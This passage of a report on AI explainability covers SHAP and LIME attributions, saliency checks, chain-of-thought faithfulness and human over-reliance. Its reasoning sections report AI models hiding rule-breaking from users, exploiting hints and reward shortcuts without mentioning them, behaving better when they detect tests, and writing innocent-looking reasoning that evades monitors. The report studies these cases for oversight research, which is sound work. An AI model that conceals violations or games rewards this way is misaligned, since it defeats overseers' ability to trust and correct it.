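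| Comparison group | Its score | Share for income | Share for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 50 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Low income, low debt | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| High income, high debt | 45 | −25 | 0 |

The applicant was refused entirely because of her debt when compared with people who have low income and low debt, and entirely because of her income when compared with people who have high income and high debt. The model and the applicant are the same in all three rows, and the arithmetic is correct. If a law requires the principal reason, there is no single answer here unless the law also specifies the comparison group.

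Users of SHAP often compare an applicant with the whole training set. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, SHAP would give income −10.625 and debt −8.125, so the letter would name income first. Suppose the bank updates the comparison group a year later, and 70% of it now has low income and low debt, with 10% in each of the other three kinds. Income now gets −4.25 and debt −15.25. If the same model refused an identical applicant, the letter would name debt first because the comparison group had changed.

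Lundberg and Lee proved that their rule is the only one of its type with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the score, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's usual settings don't satisfy all three. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing up a score, but it doesn't determine which comparison group to use, and the applicant may not have wanted the score divided up at all.

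Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. A model with 23 inputs has 2²³ subsets of inputs, or about 8.4 million, so most software estimates the shares. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. The software can then combine one person's debt with another's income and have the network score someone who earns €15,000 and has a €400,000 mortgage. The training data may include nobody like that, but the score for this imaginary person still affects the real applicant's letter.

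### Checking explanations of images

Explanations of image classifiers are usually heat maps, and a convincing map may only trace the outlines of the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depended on what a network had learned, using two experiments that work for almost any explanation method.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that describes the network's reasoning should then no longer resemble the original. In the second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

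The simplest method, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map whether or not the network retained what it had learned in training. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model.

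A third group of methods fell in between. Integrated Gradients, a close relative of SHAP, still produced a map with a recognisable bird after much of the network had been randomised. The plus and minus signs in the map were scrambled, so a numerical comparison could detect the change, but a radiologist viewing a map of only each pixel's strength could not.

Later work complicated the findings about the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. On images built from several objects, where the object that determined the label was known, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from a version of SHAP did change when the network's numbers were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*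 (2025) applied the test to an image model with built-in explanations, and the model's maps changed greatly.

The test can rule out a map that ignores the model, but it can't show that a map is right. A program that turned the network's numbers into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because different numbers would give different dots. A developer who suspects that a skin-cancer model relies on surgical ink can treat the heat map as a lead, then erase the ink from the photographs and see whether the diagnoses change. Adebayo and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that attackers can manipulate explanations.

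### Why methods disagree, and what they cannot answer

The refused loan applicant could have received several explanations. LIME, with one choice of weights, deducts 25 points for income and 20 for debt. SHAP, with one choice of comparison group, deducts points only for debt. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that either higher income or lower debt would have been enough, since the resulting scores of 45 and 40 are both above the cut-off. All three are calculated correctly, but they answer different questions, and the bank would probably not mention in its letter which question it had asked.

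In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues named conflicts between explanation methods the disagreement problem. They found that practitioners had no agreed way of resolving these conflicts and often relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A bank that can run five methods and choose one afterwards can give the reason likely to draw the fewest complaints.

Some questions are beyond whole families of methods. In Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the setting is a user who sees only the shares and wants to know how the model would behave if one input changed slightly. She might want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The theorems cover methods that have two properties:

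- the shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the comparison group;
- if the model simply adds up separate effects of each input, each share depends only on that input's own effect.

For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, users of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about the model's behavior.

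An example with a single input shows why. Suppose two models both score an applicant 540 at an income of €30,000 and 600 at €50,000. In the first, the score rises steadily by 3 points per €1,000. In the second, it falls to 530 at €35,000 before climbing to 600. An applicant earning €30,000, compared with a person earning €50,000, gets a share of −60 from either model, because the shares must add up to the gap between the two scores. If she earned €5,000 more, her score would rise to 555 under the first model and fall to 530 under the second, but nobody could tell from the −60 which model was scoring her.

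A share of zero can mislead in the same way. In the earlier table, income gets exactly 0 when the comparison group also has low income, yet a higher income would raise the applicant's score from 20 to 45. Bilodeau and colleagues found an example in medical research, where a team concluded from near-zero shares that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be right, but near-zero shares alone don't support it.

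The main theorem concerns the worst case, so many individual SHAP explanations can still point in the right direction, but it doesn't give the user a way to identify them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a theoretical setting with simpler models and in experiments on eight standard table and image datasets. Simply measuring the effect of a small change was often more reliable than the sophisticated methods.

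The theorem doesn't apply when the model has a simple enough form. If a model adds 4 points per €1,000 of income, an applicant earning €10,000 less than the average gets a share of −40, and anyone who knows the model is linear can divide by −10 to recover the 4. A supplier can also constrain a more flexible model during training. If the score can never fall as income rises, as in the constrained credit model of Chen and colleagues, the second model in the example is impossible. The applicant would then know that more income couldn't lower her score, but not how much it would raise it.

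*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found another impossibility, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. As a partial remedy, it proposes giving shares to groups of inputs. In the loan example, the bank could report that low income and high debt together lowered the score by 30 points, without splitting the 30 points between them. That is less informative, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary division.

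The other remedy is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then running the model many times to find out. If the applicant needs to know whether more income would help, the bank can score copies of her application at €31,000, €32,000 and so on up to €40,000. These ten queries give an exact answer at each income tested. The same operation finds counterfactual explanations, so the people who defended those on legal grounds seem to have made a good technical choice too.

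Elia and colleagues treat unfaithful explanations as a risk to manage during development. They score LIME and SHAP explanations on fidelity (how well they match the model) and robustness (how stable they are). The score would catch a badly fitted formula or an unstable sample. It might not catch a poor choice of comparison group, because each row of the SHAP table is stable and adds up correctly.

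### Why written reasoning is not a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to solve the problem. For example, a bank might ask such a model whether an applicant's letter gives a good reason for a missed payment. The model might write several paragraphs weighing the evidence, and a loan officer could read this chain of thought as she would a colleague's notes.

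A chain of thought is output, produced in the same way as the answer. The model writes a piece of a word at a time, taking the text so far as input and carrying out billions of arithmetic operations that nobody sees for each piece. Unlike a software log that records each operation as it happens, a chain of thought doesn't have to describe the operations that produced it. Because the model learned to write from human explanations, it can produce a plausible account of reasoning whether or not it computed the answer that way.

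In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That is a valid way to add, but the model had not used it.

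A model's written reasoning still has some connection to its computation. On a hard problem, a model may need more steps than it can complete while producing a single word or part of a word, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring this reasoning gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They call such monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how development decisions affect it.

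The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its software tools. In its chain of thought, the model identified a rule it had to follow and a way to comply, and then broke the rule. Its reply to the user concealed this, while the chain of thought revealed both the violation and the concealment. This is a single case, but it shows why a chain of thought can be worth keeping even if it is unreliable.

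### Measuring what the reasoning leaves out

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to identify something that influenced the answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Others suggested the model had obtained the answer improperly. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch.

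Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following hints to wrong answers earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

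Hints in exam questions are artificial, and these models are now well over a year old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The design is still useful, and it doesn't require access to a model's internals. A bank could give a language model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's postcode. If the postcode changed the recommendation in 200 pairs and the reasoning mentioned it in only 50 of them, the written reasons would omit a cause of the decision in three quarters of those pairs.

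Later evidence is mostly about whether models' reasoning remains useful for monitoring them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked this in its tests of leading models before release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Some systems may also show less of their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

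A second worry is that a model may be able to control what appears in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. The ability doesn't prove that a model leaves things out to deceive, but it makes harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour.

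The accuracy of a model's explanation matters more when a monitor has little else to check. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If an agent deletes a bank's records, the deletion appears in the system's logs whatever the agent wrote. But if it recommends refusing an applicant because of her surname and writes that her income looked unstable, the recommendation alone would look ordinary.

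### A penalty that taught a model to stay silent

Training can accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high mark without doing the task, such as writing code that detects the test and returns the expected result.

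Cheng quotes the results from Google's report. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

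If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 at the start became about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would then have added far more unmentioned shortcuts than it removed openly discussed ones. This estimate is rough because the signs measure shortcuts only indirectly.

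The penalty can train a model to stop mentioning a shortcut even if the model never plans to deceive. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts and writes about it in only one. The penalty lowers the score for that attempt, so training makes the model more likely to take the shortcut without mentioning it next time. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the decline in mentions, though the evidence still comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

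Developers could avoid this effect by not penalising what models write in their reasoning, but that may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on rewards can favour reasoning that rationalises a convenient conclusion, even if the grader never evaluates the reasoning. Suppose an honest method succeeds half the time and earns 1 point when it does. A forbidden shortcut always earns 1 point, but a monitor catches it one time in ten and deducts 3 points. The shortcut then earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points on average, while the honest method earns 0.5. Reasoning that the rule against the shortcut does not apply leads the model to take it, so training rewards that reasoning along with the result.

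A bank faces a version of this risk if it tunes a language model on how well applicants receive its explanations. If applicants complain less about letters that give their debts as the reason for a decision, and the bank rewards the model for fewer complaints, the model will probably cite debt more often, even if nobody intends it to.

### Looking inside the model

Since a model's account of itself can be wrong, researchers have also tried to read its internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They look for patterns that tend to appear along with a particular concept. This correlation does not show that a pattern affects what the model does, so researchers suppress or strengthen the pattern and check whether the model's behavior changes.

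Anthropic used this approach before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. According to the system card, researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising artificial situations. Harmful behaviour then became more common in some tests. The good results had therefore depended partly on the model detecting the test, and the researchers could show this without relying on what the model wrote.

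Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. Suppressing a pattern can also disturb other things, so a change in behaviour may have nothing to do with the concept the researchers meant to test. They can reduce this doubt by suppressing random patterns of the same strength for comparison. They can also test only the concepts they think to look for, so they may miss others, just as an auditor who never compares self-employed applicants with employees may miss a difference between the two groups.

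Access is another limit. The developer can inspect its model's internal activity, but a bank that rents the model over the internet usually can't, and neither can an applicant. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's published account of what it found. Where an inherently interpretable model performs well enough, it avoids this problem because anyone with the points table can repeat the calculation.

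### Which claims each explanation can support

For the bank, the practical question is which sentences it can put in a letter or tell its supervisor. Each method supports some claims that the bank can defend and some tempting ones that it can't:

| Explanation | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a points table | "High debt took 12 points off your score" | "The debt figure we used was correct" |
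| Counterfactual, checked by running the model | "With €5,000 more income, this version would have accepted you" | "Your income was the main reason" |
| SHAP | "Compared with this group, more of the gap goes to income" | "Earning more would raise your score" |
| LIME | "For similar applicants, this formula matches the model to within 4 points" | "This is the formula the model uses" |
| Heat map that passes the sanity checks | "The map depends on what the network learned" | "The highlighted area caused the diagnosis" |
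| Chain of thought | "The model wrote that it was breaking a rule" | "It mentioned no postcode, so the postcode played no part" |
| Internal activity | "Suppressing this pattern changed the behaviour" | "Nothing else influenced the result" |

If a model's chain of thought mentions breaking a rule, an overseer has good grounds to investigate, because a model is unlikely to mention this falsely. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the model followed the rules. A bank can therefore use a language model's reasoning to find problems, but it shouldn't copy that reasoning into a refusal letter as the reason for the decision.

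Counterfactuals are the best of the post-hoc methods because anyone with access to the model can check them. The bank can change one figure, run the same version again and see whether the decision changes. With SHAP, a second run confirms only that the software followed its own rule. A regulator who wants accurate reasons for a neural network's decisions could therefore set two requirements that don't depend on anyone understanding the network. The bank would have to keep the old version and allow test queries, and it would have to name the comparison group whenever it calls something the main reason.

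## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An accurate explanation of what a model did can still be useless to the person who reads it. A bank that explains its loan model's predictions might want loan officers to notice the model's mistakes, officers to make better decisions overall, or refused applicants to be able to contest or change the result. Researchers have tested the first two effects in experiments, usually by giving some people an explanation and others only the prediction. The third is harder to test because someone has to follow applicants after the refusal.

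### Catching the model's mistakes

Rudin argued that a readable model makes its omissions obvious. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a similar idea on 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were nearly always the same, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

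People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed a hidden eight-input model, even though following the formula would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

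The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and their last two experiments were consistent with this. When participants priced every apartment before seeing a model, those then shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a flat fee, so an officer who uses the same points table every day might notice more.

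Expertise did not solve the problem in a study of hospital staff. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from descriptions and X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023. About half of the participants who got AI predictions also got heat maps of the X-rays as explanations. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

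| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one.

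According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to work out what the coloured areas meant and realise that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia.

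### Making better decisions on average

Explanations may slightly improve decisions in general, even if they seldom expose a serious fault. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options, such as predicting whether a borrower will default. People who had AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone.

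If performance follows a bell curve, a random person given predictions and explanations would outperform a random unaided person about 64% of the time, but would outperform a random person given just the predictions only about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions.

Even the small advantage is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in its design or reporting that could distort the result. The advantage was 0.28 in the high-risk studies but 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07, which was also not significant.

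Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the difference between the types of explanation was not significant. This is weak evidence against putting counterfactuals in refusal letters, because the participants were judging cases, while a refused applicant wants to know what would change the outcome of her own.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactuals above two other explanation methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't measure whether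 hospital staff would diagnose better with the explanations. Similarly, a bank that surveyed its officers about a new explanation tool would not learn whether the tool improved their decisions.

### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its incorrect output. Explanations can encourage this because the reasons given for a wrong answer can sound as good as those for a right one. Language models are particularly good at writing convincing reasons for wrong answers.

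In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

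The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. The extremely persuasive style seemed to put some people off, and it also slowed them down. When the researchers separated the model's right and wrong predictions, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. They had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

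An invented example shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the loan model gives the right recommendation on 75 of 100 applications, and an officer who overrides a wrong recommendation always reaches the right decision:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 75 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 25 | 10 | 16 |
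| Wrong recommendations caught, out of 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The officer gains six correct decisions by trusting good recommendations and loses six by trusting bad ones. She now catches 36% of the model's errors instead of 60%, so the explanation has made her worse at her job if that job is to stop those errors. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because the gains and losses cancel out there.

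The net effect depends on how often the model is right. If an explanation raised reliance on right and wrong recommendations by the same number of percentage points, accuracy would improve slightly, because this model is right three times as often as it is wrong. If a model were usually wrong about self-employed applicants, the same increase in reliance would harm them.

Marusich and colleagues cite research in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Technical training may not be enough to protect people from being misled. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which charts from tools such as LIME and SHAP often gave data scientists a false sense of security.

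*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial in which 101 radiologists, randomly assigned to four groups, each worked through 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

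The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only the diagnosis. But the model was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and on 75% when it didn't, so some of the gain probably came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. However, this excluded cases where the advice could have made the most difference, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. It is therefore unclear from this trial how much the explanation helped.

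Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues had thought the list might keep doctors from settling on one answer too early. The comparison isn't quite fair because the model's first choices on the list were wrong more often, and possibly on harder cases, but the result is a reason to test a format before assuming it makes people more critical.

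### Conditions under which explanations helped

Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They compared people working with AI against a demanding standard, the better of the person or the AI working alone, and found that the combination did worse on average.

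In studies that gave people explanations but never told them the right answer, people working with a model performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In studies that also gave the right answer after each case, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. One interpretation is that people need to see what explanations look like when the model is wrong before they can use them to spot its mistakes.

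Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback of this kind, and none randomly varied it, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt this theory, because participants were told after every choice whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. Perhaps 20 choices, after six for practice, were too few to learn from.

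Loan officers find out whether a borrower repaid only months or years later, and they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank could train its officers on old loans by showing them an application with the model's score and explanation, asking for a decision, and immediately revealing whether the borrower repaid. The training could cover only people the bank had lent to, so officers would see few of the cases that the model would now refuse.

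Explanations seem more useful when people can compare them with what they already know. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret their hospital case using the work of Tim Miller, who thinks AI systems should stop recommending one answer and defending it. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", presents evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the decision to the person. A loan officer would see the evidence in the file that an applicant will repay and the evidence that she won't, but no recommendation. Weighing this evidence takes more effort than accepting a score, and the approach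 may suit a bank's disputed cases better than the thousands it decides each week. The radiologists' results also give reason for caution about this approach, although their list ranked the diagnoses and so still recommended one.

An explanation can also help people decide when to leave a task to the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts earned money for accurate predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Those who first received an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Such an explanation might help an officer realise that she is no better than the model at judging ordinary salaried applicants, and spend her time on the others.

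Stating an AI's uncertainty may sometimes work better than explaining its output, as Schnurr suggested, and some experimental evidence supports this. Marusich and colleagues report that in an earlier study on similar tasks, people made better decisions when they saw the AI's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. However, the review by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that showing an AI's confidence made people and AI together perform better than whichever of the two was better alone.

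Results may not carry over from one task to another, so a bank can't assume that what helped dermatologists will help its officers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the value of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

### Contesting or changing a refusal

The law entitles refused applicants to an explanation largely so that they can contest the decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts whether common explanation methods were good enough for that purpose. They contacted about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of a credit model's refusals of two customers, one correctly rated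 high-risk and the other wrongly.

Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a pair of counterfactuals, and a pair of if-then rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have reversed it.

| Explanation (number of experts) | Clear to an ordinary customer? | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
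|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model (9) | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one refusal (8) | Divided | Divided | Mostly no |
| Counterfactuals (6) | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| If-then rules (4) | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee had trouble despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. Several wanted plain text instead of charts. The experts' answers were much the same whether or not the model had rated the customer correctly.

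One expert thought the counterfactuals would please a customer who wanted to improve her finances and reapply, but could not see how they would help her tell whether the bank had discriminated against her. Another expert, commenting on SHAP, said customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

The table contains too few answers to rank the methods. The experts were also guessing what an ordinary customer would understand. State and colleagues did not test the explanations on customers, and they assumed that the bank's explanations accurately described its model, which a real applicant can't take for granted.

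None of the experiments and reviews above followed people after a refusal, so they can't show whether an explanation leads to more successful challenges or better second applications. A bank could test this by randomly sending some refused applicants the principal reasons alone and others the same reasons with a counterfactual. After a year, it would compare how many in each group had corrected an error, won a complaint, or reapplied and got a loan. It should also check whether those who got a loan repaid it, since some might have learned to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

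The trial would have to be fairly large. If 5% of applicants normally contest a refusal, the bank would need about 2,200 letters of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 7%. A large lender could manage this easily, but a small one would have to pool its results with other lenders.

### Rules that rely on a human overseer

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the loan officer should be able to interpret the model's output and to overrule it. The apartment experiments show that being able to interpret a model's output doesn't guarantee being able to overrule it. A supplier that tested only whether officers understood the scores could therefore get excellent results even if the officers missed most of the model's errors.

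A better test would directly measure how many of the model's errors officers catch. The bank could give officers a set of old applications, including some where it knows the model's recommendation is wrong, and count how many of those recommendations they overrule with and without the explanation. It would need about 65 wrong recommendations in each version of the test to distinguish the catch rates of 60% and 36% in the invented example, and more if only a few officers took part. An officer who overruled every recommendation would catch every error, so the bank should also count how often officers overrule correct recommendations.

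Explanations could also affect whether a decision counts as made by a person under the GDPR. If a persuasive explanation leads officers to uphold nearly all the model's refusals, the bank will find it harder to argue that a person decided, even if it introduced the explanation to support human review.

A regulator should therefore not accept an explanation screen as a safeguard unless the bank can show that its officers catch errors when they use it. If the officers don't, the bank has to reduce the risk another way, for example by testing the model for bias before officers see its scores. In the hospital study, the heat maps barely reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models, while keeping those models out of use would have avoided it entirely.

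## How far transparency duties are carried out

Researchers have measured disclosure fairly well for the largest AI models, but hardly at all for systems like the bank's loan model. Most of the EU AI Act's duties on such systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well suppliers and banks will meet them. The closest evidence comes from studies of general-purpose models, hiring tools, government algorithms and medical devices. Most of these studies count published documents, which is much easier than checking whether the documents are true or whether anyone understood them.

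### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports addressing each indicator. For the other six, the team searched public documents with the help of an AI agent.

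Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

Sorted roughly by stage, the average company met these shares of the indicators:

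| Stage | Subject | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| | Computing power, energy and water used | 26% |
| | How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Testing | Risks | 32% |
| | Capabilities | 40% |
| Deployment | Release process and terms | 69% |
| | Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Monitoring | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
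| | Effects after release, such as who uses it | 29% |
| | Handling of flaws and incidents | 43% |

Companies disclose the most about the terms on which they offer a model, and the least about how they made it and what happens after its release. All 13 companies published terms of use and a log of changes. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on release. None adequately reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer.

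IBM scored 95, so most of these disclosures are clearly possible, but xAI and Midjourney scored only 14. IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than its rivals, since it put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, a small sum for a leading developer. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the indicators was proprietary. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods.

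A company's transparency seems to depend partly on who its customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. This is mildly encouraging for the bank, although Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

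Few of the 100 indicators correspond to a legal duty to publish, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke the law. Even under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, most of the information goes to authorities and business customers rather than the public.

### Why the average score fell

The average score was 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists this 17-point fall among its key findings. But the two averages cover different companies, and the published scores show how much that matters:

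| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | Just over 60 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | 22 |

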